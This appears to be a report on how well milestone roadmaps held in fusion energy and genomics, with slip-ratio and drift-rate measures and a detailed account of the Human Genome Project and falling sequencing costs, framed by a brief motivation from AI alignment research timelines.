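# How well milestone roadmaps held in fusion energy, genomics and semiconductors, and what they suggest for AI alignment research

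## What a milestone roadmap promises and how to tell whether it held

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, ended in April 2003. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who all helped run it, report in *The Human Genome Project* that it finished more than two years early and cost less than planners had expected. Chipmakers and their suppliers began writing shared roadmaps in 1992, and for about two decades the industry shrank the features on its chips broadly in step with them. In 1976, US government planners took 1998 as their reference date for a demonstration fusion reactor, but nobody has built one yet. *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), a survey by the European Union's fusion organisation, Fusion for Energy, counts 83 fusion devices operating, under construction or planned in China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. No device yet combines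 high fusion performance with the duration, repeatability and supporting technology needed for practical electricity generation.

Fusion energy, genomics and semiconductors all used milestone roadmaps, which are published plans that divide a research goal into intermediate results and give each a date.

The record of such plans bears on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. An alignment agenda is a research programme in that field with its own method. How long an agenda takes matters more than in most sciences. A fusion plant that arrives twenty years late still produces electricity. But developers need alignment results before AI systems become capable enough for a failure to be very dangerous or impossible to correct, and nobody knows when that will be.

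### Roadmaps, baselines and re-baselining

People use the word "roadmap" loosely. Probably the best-known definition comes from Galvin (1998), a former chief executive of Motorola, who in *Science Roadmaps* called a roadmap "an extended look at the future of a chosen field of inquiry", put together from the knowledge and imagination of the people who drive that field. The definition doesn't mention dates, so such a roadmap can be useful for years without anyone being able to say whether it held. The semiconductor roadmaps were partly like this too, since IEEE's *Roadmaps (technology Planning)*, an overview from the electrical engineers' professional body, describes them as a consensus across firms about the technical problems of the next ten to fifteen years.

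A milestone roadmap should give the result, the date, and a test of whether the result has arrived for each milestone. The genome project's leaders thought they had gone further towards this than anyone in biology before them. Collins and colleagues report that most of the project's goals came with a timetable, intermediate milestones and objective checks on data quality. They considered deadlines worthless if nobody tracked them, and they describe how the funding agencies employed staff to watch for slippage.

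Large projects usually turn the roadmap into a baseline, the officially approved schedule, scope and cost against which managers measure progress. The ITER Organization, which is building a large international fusion experiment in southern France, refers to agreed scope, schedule and cost in its *Press Conference Summary* (2024). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, refers to cost, schedule and performance goals. Both versions tie the date to a particular result and a particular budget, because a date is hard to judge without them.

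Re-baselining replaces the approved schedule with a new one, and the project is then judged on time or late against the new dates. GAO's *The Change Process*, a guide to schedule control, explains that keeping an unrealistic baseline can do harm because very large recorded delays can hide new problems that managers could still fix. A new baseline therefore normally erases the old delays from the record. The guide adds that re-baselining should be rare, and that a programme that does it often may not understand its own scope or may lack the discipline to make realistic estimates.

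GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) surveyed a random sample of 180 of the US government's 778 major computing projects and estimated that about 48 percent had been re-baselined at least once. Of those, about half had been re-baselined at least twice, and 11 percent four times or more. Managers most often cited changes in requirements or scope (55 percent) and changes in funding (44 percent). These percentages describe computing projects and do not carry over to fusion or genomics, but the same bookkeeping problem can arise there. GAO had found earlier that re-baselining in the Defense Department reset measured cost growth to zero, so Congress could not see how far a programme had moved from its first full baseline. Congress then required the department to report against the original baseline as well as the current one.

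Anyone judging an old roadmap should follow the same practice, because the original baseline shows whether the people who wrote the roadmap could predict what would happen, while the current one is the right tool for running the project. Re-baselining doesn't prove failure, since the genome project had five-year plans in 1990, 1993 and 1998 and revisited its goals each time.

### Forecasts, targets and conditional promises

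A date in a roadmap can be a forecast, a target or a conditional promise, and the wording often does not show which. A forecast is a prediction of when a result will come. A target is a date by which somebody wants it. A conditional promise is a commitment to deliver it by a date if some condition is met, and in publicly funded research that condition is usually funding.

Software managers face a similar problem. In *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, McConnell distinguishes estimates, targets and commitments, and notes that executives who ask for an estimate often want a commitment or a plan to hit a target. A target can be desirable, or even mandatory, and still not be achievable.

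A missed date means something different for a forecast, a target and a conditional promise. If a forecast misses badly, the forecaster either misjudged the work or judged it reasonably and was unlucky. A missed target is weaker evidence about anyone's judgement, since the person who set it may never have thought it likely to be met. A conditional promise can be broken only if its condition was met. If a plan depended on funding that never came, the planners aren't to blame for missing the date, but they also can't claim that full funding would have produced the result on time, because it was never tried.

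The clearest example of a conditional promise is the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). Its planners acknowledged that others would decide the budget, so they drew up five funding paths. The fastest aimed at a demonstration reactor around 1990 and the reference path at 1998, while on the slowest a practical fusion power system might never exist. Quoting only the 1998 date leaves out the funding condition. The planners noted that the date also depended on how optimistic one was about the technical results and how much risk the programme would accept in moving from one machine to the next.

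Today's fusion dates are harder to classify. Fusion for Energy warns that many of the dates given for demonstration machines in the 2030s and early 2040s are targets set by programmes or developers, and that their schedules have not been independently validated. Evidence from US defence programmes suggests treating such dates with caution. *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020) analysed more than 200 major programmes and subprogrammes and described a tendency of the military services to "sell" their programmes with optimistic schedules. Programmes that began with realistic schedules slipped less. People who write funding proposals have a reason to choose early dates, even though those dates may look like forecasts.

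### Three questions

Most of what one would want to know about an old milestone is whether it was reached by its date, whether the result was the one originally specified, and whether the assumed funding was provided.

The date question sounds simple, and mostly is, as long as the date comes from the original plan.

The question about the result causes much of the difficulty, because a project can meet a date by delivering less, or miss it while building something better. ITER's 2016 baseline scheduled "First Plasma", a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value, for 2025, and full plasma current for 2033. The baseline proposed in 2024 starts instead with research operations in 2034, in a much more complete machine. The delay is nine years if we compare the first operation in each plan, three years if we compare full magnetic energy (from 2033 to 2036), and four if we compare the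 start of operation with the intended fuel, deuterium and tritium (from 2035 to 2039). All three figures are correct. The ITER Organization emphasizes the smaller ones, and there is a decent argument for that, since the 2025 test would have achieved little, but that test was a milestone in the approved plan and it did not happen.

Judging whether a roadmap held requires a specification written before the result came in. Collins and colleagues printed the genome project's goals in a table next to what the project achieved and when, which makes checking fairly easy, but many programmes leave no such record.

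Checking whether funding matched the plan means accounting for timing and inflation. A budget that reaches the planned total ten years late has not met the roadmap's assumption, and neither has one that matches the plan in dollars after prices have doubled. Funding also affects how to interpret the answers to the other two questions. A late result is weak evidence against the planners' technical judgement if the project received half its planned budget, and much stronger evidence if it received all of it. A result that arrived on time at three times the cost shows that extra money could keep the work on schedule, which is not quite what the roadmap promised.

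### The slip ratio

To compare a five-year delay on a ten-year plan with a five-year delay on a thirty-year plan, it helps to divide. The slip ratio is the time a milestone took, divided by the time the plan allowed, with both counted from the date of the plan:

slip ratio = (year reached − year of plan) ÷ (year due − year of plan)

Suppose a laboratory publishes a plan in 2000 for a working prototype due in 2010, and the prototype first runs in 2015. The plan allowed ten years and the work took fifteen, so the slip ratio is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 is on time and anything below 1 is early.

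Suppose the laboratory had re-baselined in 2008 and moved the prototype's date to 2015. Measured from the new plan, the prototype took all of its allotted seven years, a ratio of 1.0. That ratio is correct for the new plan, but only the 1.5 from the original plan measures whether the roadmap of 2000 held.

Defence analysts use nearly the same measure. Dwyer takes the time from a programme's formal start to the point where the first units can operate, and reports the percentage by which it exceeded the original estimate, so growth of 50 percent corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. Dwyer reviews earlier studies of programmes begun between 1997 and 2015, which found growth of zero to more than 100 percent on systems that took about seven years to field. A ratio of 2 is therefore not exceptional, even for hardware that a government has formally decided to buy.

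The ratio can make a small delay look large on a short plan. A one-year delay gives a ratio of 1.5 on a two-year plan and 1.05 on a twenty-year plan, so it is best to give the years alongside the ratio.

Many of the interesting milestones, especially in fusion, have not been reached. For these, the formula gives only a lower bound, using the current year in place of the year reached. If the invented laboratory still had no prototype in 2026, its slip ratio would be at least 26 ÷ 10 = 2.6, and the bound would rise by 0.1 every year until the prototype worked. Before the due date, the bound is below 1 and doesn't measure lateness. If the laboratory gives up, the bound keeps rising but soon stops measuring how hard the problem is, and the money question becomes more useful.

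Leaving unfinished milestones out of a comparison makes the record look too good, because they are disproportionately the late ones. Including all of them also distorts the comparison, because a programme that started last year has had no time to slip. Dwyer therefore counts an unfinished programme only if at least five years have passed since its start. Unfinished milestones have only a minimum ratio, so an average can't be calculated, but a median sometimes can. If five milestones have ratios of 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, at least 1.8 and at least 2.3, the median is 1.4 however long the last two take.

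### The drift rate

The slip ratio needs a plan and, ideally, an outcome. Where there is no outcome yet but people have been making forecasts for decades, one can look at how the forecasts move. The drift rate is the change in the forecast "years remaining" per calendar year:

drift rate = (years remaining in the later forecast − years remaining in the earlier one) ÷ (years between the two forecasts)

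Suppose a panel of experts in 2000 expects a result in 2020, twenty years away. In 2010 the panel expects it in 2025, fifteen years away. The years remaining fell by five over ten years, so the drift rate is −5 ÷ 10 = −0.5. If the forecast date had held, the rate would have been −1. At a rate of 0, the forecast date moves a year later every year, and above 0 it moves more than a year later every year.

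The drift rate also allows a crude correction. If the panel's predicted wait keeps shrinking by only half a year each year, the remaining fifteen years will take thirty, and the result will arrive in 2040 instead of 2025. This assumes the drift stays constant, which it may not.

Project managers have long plotted the same information in a chart called a milestone trend analysis, which microTOOL's *What is a Milestone Trend Analysis?* explains. The horizontal axis shows when each forecast was made, and the vertical axis shows the predicted date. A flat line means the date is holding, and a rising line means it is slipping. The slope of the line is the drift rate plus one.

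Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plot fusion predictions made between 1986 and 2025 in this way, with one straight-line fit for demonstration and pilot plants and another for commercial power. They conclude that a conventional magnetic fusion reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future. They also repeat the complaint that the conditions for break-even in magnetic fusion have stayed "20 years away" for more than half a century. Taken literally, that is a drift rate of 0.

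Both authors argue against ITER and for rival approaches to fusion, so the conclusion suits them, although other people compiled the predictions. A bigger problem is that the plot pools forecasts by different people about different machines. If start-ups predicting very early dates enter the field, the pooled forecast gets earlier even if no one else has changed their mind. Successive forecasts from one institution for one milestone avoid this problem.

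Even a clean series can mislead if nobody updates it. microTOOL's guide describes lines that stay flat for years and then jump just before the due date, because the team hid its problems or stayed too optimistic. An official date can also stand for years after everyone involved has given up on it. According to the ITER Organization, the public had known since October 2020 that First Plasma could not be achieved in 2025, but the replacement baseline did not go to the project's governing council until June 2024. A drift rate calculated from ITER's approved dates over those years would have been −1.

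## The Human Genome Project, 1990–2003

The managers of the Human Genome Project replaced their first five-year plan two years before it ran out and wrote a third in 1998, so their official dates never became outdated the way ITER's did. These revisions also make the project look closer to schedule in hindsight than it was, because some of the goals its leaders later listed as met were revised versions of goals that originally had earlier dates.

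Two US agencies started the project: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, and the Department of Energy (DOE), which had studied the genetic effects of radiation for decades. The Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, joined them in the early 1990s. Twenty centres in six countries eventually produced the sequence.

### From chromosome to sequence

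DNA is a long chain built from four kinds of chemical unit called bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, spread over 24 kinds of chromosome, and sequencing means working out their order. The machines of the 1990s could read only about 500 bases at a time. Reading the pieces was slow and expensive, and it was hard to know where in the genome each piece belonged.

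The project therefore began with maps. NIH and DOE's first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), puts the genetic map first because it guides the rest of the work. Researchers make a genetic map by following markers, recognisable spots where people's DNA differs, through several generations of a family. Markers that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass from parent to child together, while distant ones often separate. Two markers are one centimorgan apart if they separate in 1 percent of transmissions, which corresponds on average to about 1 million bases.

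A physical map measures distance in bases instead. The agencies wanted to build theirs from sequence-tagged sites, short stretches of DNA that occur only once in the genome. Any laboratory could look up a site in a database and find it in its own samples, so researchers could combine maps made by different methods and check each other's results.

Researchers next clone the DNA by cutting it into large fragments and inserting each one into a bacterium or yeast cell, which copies the fragment whenever it divides. They use the markers and the overlaps between fragments to work out the order of the fragments. A team can then take one fragment whose position it knows, break many copies of it into small random pieces, and sequence those.

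Sanger sequencing, which Frederick Sanger and colleagues published in 1977, reads the small pieces. An enzyme copies a piece many times in a mixture that includes a few altered bases, and copying stops wherever an altered base goes in. This leaves copies of every possible length. Sorting the copies by length in a gel and noting which base ends each one gives the order of the bases. By 1990 machines could read the bases, using a different coloured dye for each, but people still did most of the preparation.

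A computer then joins the reads where they overlap. Since the reads fall at random, some bases are read many times and others not at all. If each base is read *c* times on average, the chance of missing a given base is about e^(−*c*), which is 37 percent for *c* = 1 and about 1 percent for *c* = 4.5. The resulting sequence, which still has gaps and uncertain bases, is called a working draft. Finishing it meant closing the gaps and resolving the uncertain bases one fragment at a time, which took far more human labour than the random reading.

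### The 1990 plan

NIH and DOE planned to determine the complete sequence of human DNA in about 15 years, at a cost of about $200 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The plan took effect on 1 October 1990, so the sequence was due in 2005.

Nobody could have sequenced the human genome with the methods of 1990. In 1988, the longest continuous human sequence was 67,000 bases, and the largest published genome of any kind was that of a virus, at 170,000 bases. Each finished base cost $2 to $5, so the human genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, or two to five times the budget for the whole project. One person with one of the best machines could finish about 2,000 bases a day and would have needed about 4,100 years to finish all 3 billion.

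For the first five years, the project's planners asked for only 10 million bases of human sequence, a third of one percent of the genome, plus about 20 million from simpler organisms such as yeast and worms. They ruled out sequencing anything as large as a whole human chromosome until the cost fell below 50 cents a base. At that price, the genome would cost $1.5 billion, which was within the budget. They wrote that improving the existing machines might not be enough, and that they would also pay for new approaches. The 2005 target therefore depended on a technical advance as well as on money.

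The other five-year goals were more concrete. The agencies wanted a genetic map with markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart, a physical map with a marker about every 100,000 bases, sequencing methods that would lower the cost to 50 cents a base, and training for about 600 scientists a year.

### 1993: good maps, slow sequencing

Three years into the project, *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* described progress as on schedule or in some respects ahead of it. Francis Collins, who had just taken over the NIH side of the project, and David Galas, who had run the DOE side, wrote the paper.

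Researchers completed the genetic map in September 1994, a year ahead of the 1990 plan, with markers one centimorgan apart. The planners had hoped to reach that resolution later.

The physical map was going less well. Collins and Galas expected a map with markers about 300,000 bases apart within two or three years. The goal was 100,000 bases, and they moved its deadline to 1998. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, noted at the time that the original deadline had been 1995. A spacing of 100,000 bases requires about 30,000 markers, and by October 1998 the project had 52,000. Counting that as the date the goal was met gives a slip ratio of 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, but the project must have passed 30,000 somewhat earlier, so the true ratio is lower.

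The project's managers worried most about sequencing. Collins and Galas thought the project might reach 50 cents a base by 1996, but at the current rate it could not sequence the whole genome by 2005. Collins told BioWorld that sequencing speed had to rise a hundredfold. The plan included a request for $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone, starting immediately, when the project's entire US budget was $170.6 million. The plan no longer included the target of 600 trainees a year, because universities could not train that many people in an interdisciplinary field.

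The new sequencing targets were modest. By September 1998, more than halfway through its 15 years, the project was to reach a rate of 50 million bases a year and a total of 80 million, counting all organisms. Even if all 80 million had been human, they would have made up less than 3 percent of the human genome. The managers planned to do nearly all of the sequencing in the second half of the project.

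The project was also short of money, though perhaps less so than Collins suggested. Its budget came within 2 percent of the projected need in 1991 and 1992. In 1993 it was $170.6 million, or 78 percent of the projected $218.9 million. Collins complained to BioWorld that he had to do the project on 60 percent of the recommended funding, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. For 1994 the planners wanted $246.8 million. The actual budget was about $170 million according to a DOE newsletter, or $190.3 million according to a later table.

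The later table appears in *Managing “Big Science”* (Lambright, 2002), a Syracuse University political scientist's outside study of how the project was run. According to Lambright, Collins worried through the mid-1990s that the project was falling behind. Robert Waterston in St. Louis and John Sulston in Cambridge, who ran two of the strongest sequencing laboratories, urged him to start sequencing at full speed and accept 99.9 percent accuracy instead of 99.99. Collins decided to pay for pilot projects first.

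### 1998: 6 percent finished

By October 1998 the project had easily beaten the sequencing targets set in 1993. It had sequenced 291 million bases, 180 million of them human, against a target of 80 million, and it could sequence 90 million bases a year against a target of 50 million. The cost had fallen to about 50 cents a base, the level the 1990 planners had wanted to reach within five years. But the human sequence covered only 6 percent of the genome, and eight of the project's 15 planned years had passed.

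The managers responded by bringing the deadline for the complete sequence forward two years, to the end of 2003. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998), a commentary in *Genome Research*, lists the goals of this third plan. By the end of 2001, a third of the sequence was to be finished and a working draft was to cover at least 90 percent of the genome. The plan also set a target rate of at least 500 million finished bases a year, at no more than 25 cents each.

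About 2,820 million bases remained. How long they would take depends almost entirely on the rate:

- at 90 million a year, the rate in 1998, about 31 years, until 2030
- at 500 million a year, the new target, 5.6 years, until the middle of 2004
- at 1,400 million a year, the rate the project reported in November 2002, two years

The target rate was therefore too low for the deadline. Even if the centres had reached 500 million bases a year on the day the plan came out, they would have finished about six months late, and the managers expected to reach that rate only by 2003. Meeting the interim goal of one-third by the end of 2001 would still leave 2 billion bases for the last two years, or a billion a year, twice the target rate. The managers did say "at least" 500 million, and a working draft would make the remaining work easier, but the centres could meet the deadline only by sequencing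 well above their published target.

Judging the project by the share of the genome it had finished would have been too pessimistic. At the average pace from 1990 to 1998, finishing the rest would have taken another 125 years. In the mid-1980s the biologist David Baltimore had estimated that the whole project would take 100 years. *Notes from a Revolution*, a retrospective in Issues in Science and Technology by former leaders of DOE's side of the project, calls that estimate about right if technology had stayed at its 1985 level.

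### The scale-up of 1999

In May 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, announced that his new company, Celera, would sequence the human genome within three years for $300 million. He planned to skip the maps and use the whole-genome shotgun method, which breaks the entire genome into random pieces and uses a computer to work out how they fit together. Most experts doubted that this could work on anything as large and repetitive as human DNA. Lambright recounts that they had also doubted it would work on a bacterium, and that NIH had refused to fund Venter's attempt, but in 1995 his team sequenced one with 1.8 million bases. Celera could also use the public project's data, which the centres released within 24 hours.

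In February 1999 the public project's centre directors met in Houston. They had sequenced less than 15 percent of the genome. Collins (2001), in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning*, gives the calculation that he brought to the meeting. He estimated that the five largest centres could together produce 30 to 36 million reads a year once their new equipment was running. With 500 bases per read and a quarter of the reads failing, the top of that range gives

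36 million × 500 × 0.75 = 13.5 billion bases,

which would cover the genome 4.5 times. Collins thought a working draft needed four to five times. The bottom of his range, 30 million reads, gives only 3.75. On the strength of this he proposed having the draft ready by the spring of 2000, about 18 months before it was due.

The directors argued for most of a day before agreeing to the new pace. Some centres would have to increase their output about tenfold within months, and in the directors' experience, attempts to grow more than two- or threefold in a year almost always failed. The new pace would also leave little time to choose fragments carefully, region by region.

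By September 1999 the centres were well behind their May projections. The plan relied on a new kind of sequencing machine that sorts the DNA copies in thin tubes, or capillaries, instead of a slab of gel, and so needs much less handling. The first machines came straight off the production line and performed poorly at full scale. Output then rose quickly. Collins reports 1 billion bases in the public databases in November 1999 and 2 billion in March 2000. In January 2000 the centres were reading 1,000 bases a second around the clock. These must be raw reads, since finished bases at that rate would have completed the genome in five weeks. The 13.5 billion raw bases in Collins's calculation would take about five months.

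The project and Celera announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000.

Sequencing this quickly could easily have ruined the quality, so the project checked the work in several ways. Collins and colleagues describe a "round robin" in which two other centres checked randomly chosen files from each centre. Later, eight scientists each took responsibility for bringing particular chromosomes up to standard, and managers could examine each of the roughly 27,000 joins between neighbouring fragments. NIH also phased out centres that could not reach the highest levels of output and efficiency, including some that had met their goals.

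This was a large change for the project. The National Research Council, whose 1988 report had recommended the project, had strongly opposed concentrating the work in a few large centres. By 1999 Collins was doing more or less that, and Lambright estimates that five centres would produce 85 percent of the sequence. Some scientists hated the change, including the British biologist Sydney Brenner, who said the project had become "a bit like Stalinist Russia".

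### Goals and results

The project finished in April 2003, twelve and a half years after its official start. The plan allowed 15 years, so the slip ratio is 12.5 ÷ 15 = 0.83. The ratios for individual goals vary more. The ratios in the table count time from the start or publication of the plan that first set each goal.

| Goal | Set in | Due | Result | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map, markers 2–5 centimorgans apart | 1990 | 1995 | 1 centimorgan, September 1994 | 0.8 |
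| Physical map, a marker every 100,000 bases (about 30,000) | 1990 | 1995, later 1998 | 52,000 markers by October 1998 | up to 1.6 |
| Sequencing at 50 cents a base | 1990 | 1995 | about 50 cents by October 1998 | up to 1.6 |
| 600 trainees a year | 1990 | 1995 | dropped in 1993 | none |
| 80 million bases in total, all organisms | 1993 | 1998 | 291 million by October 1998 | 1.0 or less |
| Working draft of 90% of the human genome | 1998 | end of 2001 | June 2000 | 0.5 |
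| 500 million bases a year at 25 cents each | 1998 | end of 2003 | 1,400 million at 9 cents, November 2002 | 0.8 |
| Human sequence | 1990 | 2005, later 2003 | gene-containing part, April 2003 | 0.8 |

The Human Genome Project beat its planned end date and the deadlines in its later plans, but not every deadline set in 1990. Collins and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2003 that those involved managed to "surmount every obstacle and beat every deadline". Their list of goals and achievements leaves out the trainees, and it also omits due dates, so the physical map looks like a plain success.

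### How much was due to Celera?

The managers gave Celera little credit. Collins accepted that competition had been an extra incentive, but called it misguided to think that the public project had been relaxed before then or that its output rose only because of the competition. Two years later, Collins and colleagues attributed the project's success to explicit milestones, decisions made by working scientists, early spending on technology, and managers who tracked progress closely. They said the real dispute with Celera was over free access to the data.

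Outsiders mostly saw it differently. Smaglik's 1998 news story in *The Scientist*, *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*, presented the working draft as a response to Celera. In *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, Collins conceded that the private announcements had had a "crystallizing effect", but insisted that the public centres would have gone ahead without them. Lambright argues that Venter created the crisis that allowed Collins to centralise the work, which NIH's culture would otherwise have resisted. He credits the project's success to leadership first, and also to competition, a clear goal, flexible organisation and political support. A study of a single success can't really establish such a ranking, since there is no similar project without those features to compare it with.

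Insiders also disagreed. The retrospective in Issues in Science and Technology concludes that the project probably would have finished later without Celera. It was written by people from DOE, which had supported the Celera effort early on and nearly made its own agreement with the company in 1999, so they may have been more willing than NIH to credit Celera.

Some of the push for speed came before Celera. Waterston and Sulston were asking for faster, rougher sequencing in the mid-1990s, and Collins was discussing how to speed up the project in December 1997, five months before Venter's announcement. The capillary machines also came before Celera. Applied Biosystems completed their design in January 1998 and believed they would be enough to meet the 2005 date. It then helped set up Celera and sold the same machines to the public centres. Tony White, who ran its parent company, told Lambright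 that "we set off an arms race".

The public project would probably have met its 2005 deadline without a competitor, but a draft by June 2000 would have been much less likely. In October 1998 the managers still planned the draft for the end of 2001, and they brought it forward by 18 months while Celera was promising a genome by 2001. The race also brought in money. Within days of Venter's announcement, the Wellcome Trust said it would double its support for Sulston's centre, to $330 million. The project finished in 2003, two years early, and the evidence doesn't settle how much of that gain it owed to Celera.

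### Did it cost less than planned?

The 1990 plan assumed spending of about $3 billion in constant dollars over 15 years. The yearly figures that Lambright reproduces add up to $3.2 billion of US spending from 1991 to 2002. (The total printed in his table is too low because it omits NIH's 2002 spending.) Adjusted for consumer price inflation, this is roughly $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Adding the project's last few months would not bring the total to $3 billion, so the managers' claim to have spent less than planned holds up.

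Most of the saving came from stopping early, because over those twelve years the agencies spent about $225 million a year in 1991 dollars, more than the $200 million they had planned. The budget did not reach the planned level in real terms until around 1995, and the largest sums came after 1998, during and after the race. The US budget rose from $303.8 million in 1998 to $434.3 million in 2002.

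US taxpayers paid for only part of the human sequence. American centres expected to produce about two-thirds of it, and the Wellcome Trust alone spent $306 million between 1992 and 2000. The US money also paid for much more than the human sequence, including the genomes of other organisms, new technology, and research on ethics and law. These totals therefore don't show the cost of sequencing one human genome.

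### What "finished" meant

The project counted human sequence as finished if it had no more than one error in 10,000 bases and no gaps except those that methods of the time could not close. This allowed at most 300,000 errors in 3 billion bases. The strictness mattered because two copies of the human genome differ at roughly one base in 1,000. At the 99.9 percent accuracy that Waterston and Sulston were willing to accept, errors would have been about as common as real differences between people, and anyone looking for the cause of a disease would have had to tell them apart.

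The project finished less of the genome than it first promised. In 1990 the goal was to finish all of it. Collins and colleagues report a narrower goal, finishing 95 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome, and a result of at least 98 percent. In a later version of the same table, DOE's *Research Goals* puts the result at 99 percent. The gene-containing part makes up about 92 percent of the genome, so by either figure the project finished about nine-tenths of human DNA.

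This exclusion was in writing more than four years before the result, which counts in the project's favour. According to *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, some of the project's advisers worried in September 1998 that, without a clearer definition of "finished", the managers could simply declare the sequence complete when 2003 came. The advisers expected the 2003 sequence to omit long repetitive regions, including the centromeres, which are the pinched sections that hold a chromosome's two copies together when a cell divides. The complete sequence would be the part of human DNA that researchers could stably clone and sequence with the technology of the day. This definition was rather convenient, though, since DNA that was too difficult to sequence didn't count as missing.

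Repetitive regions are hard to assemble because the reads are short. If the same few hundred bases recur thousands of times in a row, a 500-base read fits equally well in thousands of places, and more reads of the same length don't resolve the ambiguity. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that limits in sequencing technology kept about 8 percent of the genome out of reach for more than 20 years.

The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium filled in the rest using machines that read much longer pieces of DNA. Its paper, *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022), presented a gapless sequence of 3.055 billion bases covering every chromosome except the Y. Nearly 200 million of those bases were new, and they contain 99 genes that probably code for proteins, out of about 20,000 in the whole genome, so people looking for genes had been missing very little since 2003. But the complete sequence that NIH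 and DOE promised in 1990 took about 31.5 years instead of 15, a slip ratio of 2.1, even without counting the Y chromosome.

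## Genomics after 2003: cheap sequencing and genomic medicine

When the Human Genome Project ended, sequencing one more person would still have cost tens of millions of dollars, far too much for a hospital. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that had managed its share of the project, set target prices for sequencing and dates for reaching them. Sequencing reached those prices somewhat late. NHGRI's director, Francis Collins, had also forecast what genetics would do for patients by 2010. Those forecasts mostly failed, or came true because they were worded to require very little.

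### Two price targets

In February 2004, NIH announced two sets of grants for new sequencing technology. Sequencing a human-sized genome then cost $10 million to $50 million. In *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004), NIH aimed to cut this to $100,000 and thought a working method, or even an early commercial machine, might be possible within five years. In *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies* (2004), it aimed for $1,000, which it expected to take as long as ten years. That October, NHGRI announced grants to 11 teams for the $100,000 target and seven for the $1,000 target.

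NIH also defined what counted as a genome. The sequence had to be at least as good as the draft mouse genome of December 2002, which researchers had assembled from scratch. But NIH was also willing to fund re-sequencing, which reads a person's DNA in short pieces and places each piece by comparing it with the existing human sequence. Re-sequencing is easier, and NIH expected it to arrive sooner, but it can miss large rearrangements of the DNA.

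Jeffery Schloss, who ran the programme, describes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* how NIH's genome staff had learned to fund this kind of work in the early 1990s. NIH's usual reviewers preferred research that tests a hypothesis, and some thought laboratories could develop technology on the side, without a separate grant for it. The staff set up separate review panels, openly asked for risky projects, and recruited physicists and engineers.

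### How the price fell

Researchers expected that sequencing a genome on the capillary machines of 2004 would never cost less than perhaps $5 million. The alternative was to read a huge number of DNA fragments at once. A technician fixes the fragments to a surface, and an enzyme builds a copy of each one, a base at a time. Each new base gives off light, and a camera records the whole surface after every step. Because the fragments share a surface, one round of chemicals adds a base to every copy, and the cost per base falls as engineers fit more fragments onto the surface.

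*The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, explains that the sequencing centres NHGRI funded reported their costs, every three months for most of the period, and NHGRI used these to calculate the cost of a genome of 3 billion bases. The centres switched to the new machines in January 2008. Between October 2007 and October 2009 the cost of sequencing a million bases fell about 500-fold, from $397 to 78 cents. The cost of a genome fell only 100-fold, from $7.1 million to $70,333, because the new machines produced shorter reads and NHGRI therefore assumed 30 reads of each base instead of six. Even the 100-fold fall was far faster than Moore's law, the chip industry's doubling every two years.

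How late the $1,000 genome was depends on how strictly one reads the target. The slip ratios here count from February 2004.

| Target | Due | Reached | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, re-sequencing | 2009 | August–October 2009 | 1.1 |
| $1,000 in 2004 dollars, re-sequencing | 2014 | October 2015 | 1.2 |
| $1,000 in current dollars, re-sequencing | 2014 | February 2019 | 1.5 |
| $1,000, assembled from scratch | 2014 | not by 2020 | at least 1.6 |

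The October 2015 price was $1,245, or about $975 after adjusting for consumer price inflation since 2004. The February 2019 date comes from the cost per million bases. (Wetterstrand and LoTempio's table of costs per genome shows the price passing $1,000 in November 2019, but from 2016 on its entries run three quarters behind the costs they were calculated from.)

The price fell unevenly. It dropped by a factor of nine between October 2009 and October 2011, to $7,743, and at that pace would have fallen below $1,000 in the second half of 2013. Instead it stayed between about $4,000 and $6,600 for three years, then fell by two-thirds in one quarter of 2015, when a new generation of Illumina machines came into use. According to NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program*, the programme culminated in 2014, before the 2015 drop.

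In April 2010, Collins expected the price of sequencing a genome to fall below $1,000 in three to five years. The 2004 forecast had been ten years, so the expected wait had shrunk by about six years in six, a drift rate close to −1. The predicted date had stayed at about 2014, which turned out to be too early.

NIH was less accurate about the method. It had expected that reading many fragments at once would bring the price of a genome down to $100,000, and that reaching $1,000 would take basic research on more radical methods. Its main example was the nanopore, a hole about the size of a DNA molecule that would be used to identify the bases of a strand as it passed through. Nanopore machines were later built and can read pieces of 150,000 bases. But reading many fragments at once, which NIH had backed for the $100,000 target, also brought the price down to $1,000. This suggests that a roadmap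 can be right about the date and wrong about the method if the funder supports more than one method.

It is hard to say how much of the fall in sequencing costs NHGRI caused. Wetterstrand and LoTempio credit its large sequencing centres and technology grants with creating the conditions for it, but the companies that built the machines also had plenty of reason to make them cheaper.

### What the price covered

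The quoted price included labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the machines, with their cost spread over three years. NHGRI excluded quality checks, management of individual projects and computing equipment. It also excluded nearly all of the analysis, including identifying a person's variants and working out what they mean, which is most of what a doctor needs from sequencing.

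NHGRI's price for a human genome was also an estimate, because until 2009 the sequencing centres mostly sequenced other things and NHGRI extrapolated from their costs. Real projects could cost more. NHGRI's estimate for a human-sized genome in October 2005 was $13.8 million, while the dog genome, which is similar in size and was published that year, had cost about $30 million over the whole project.

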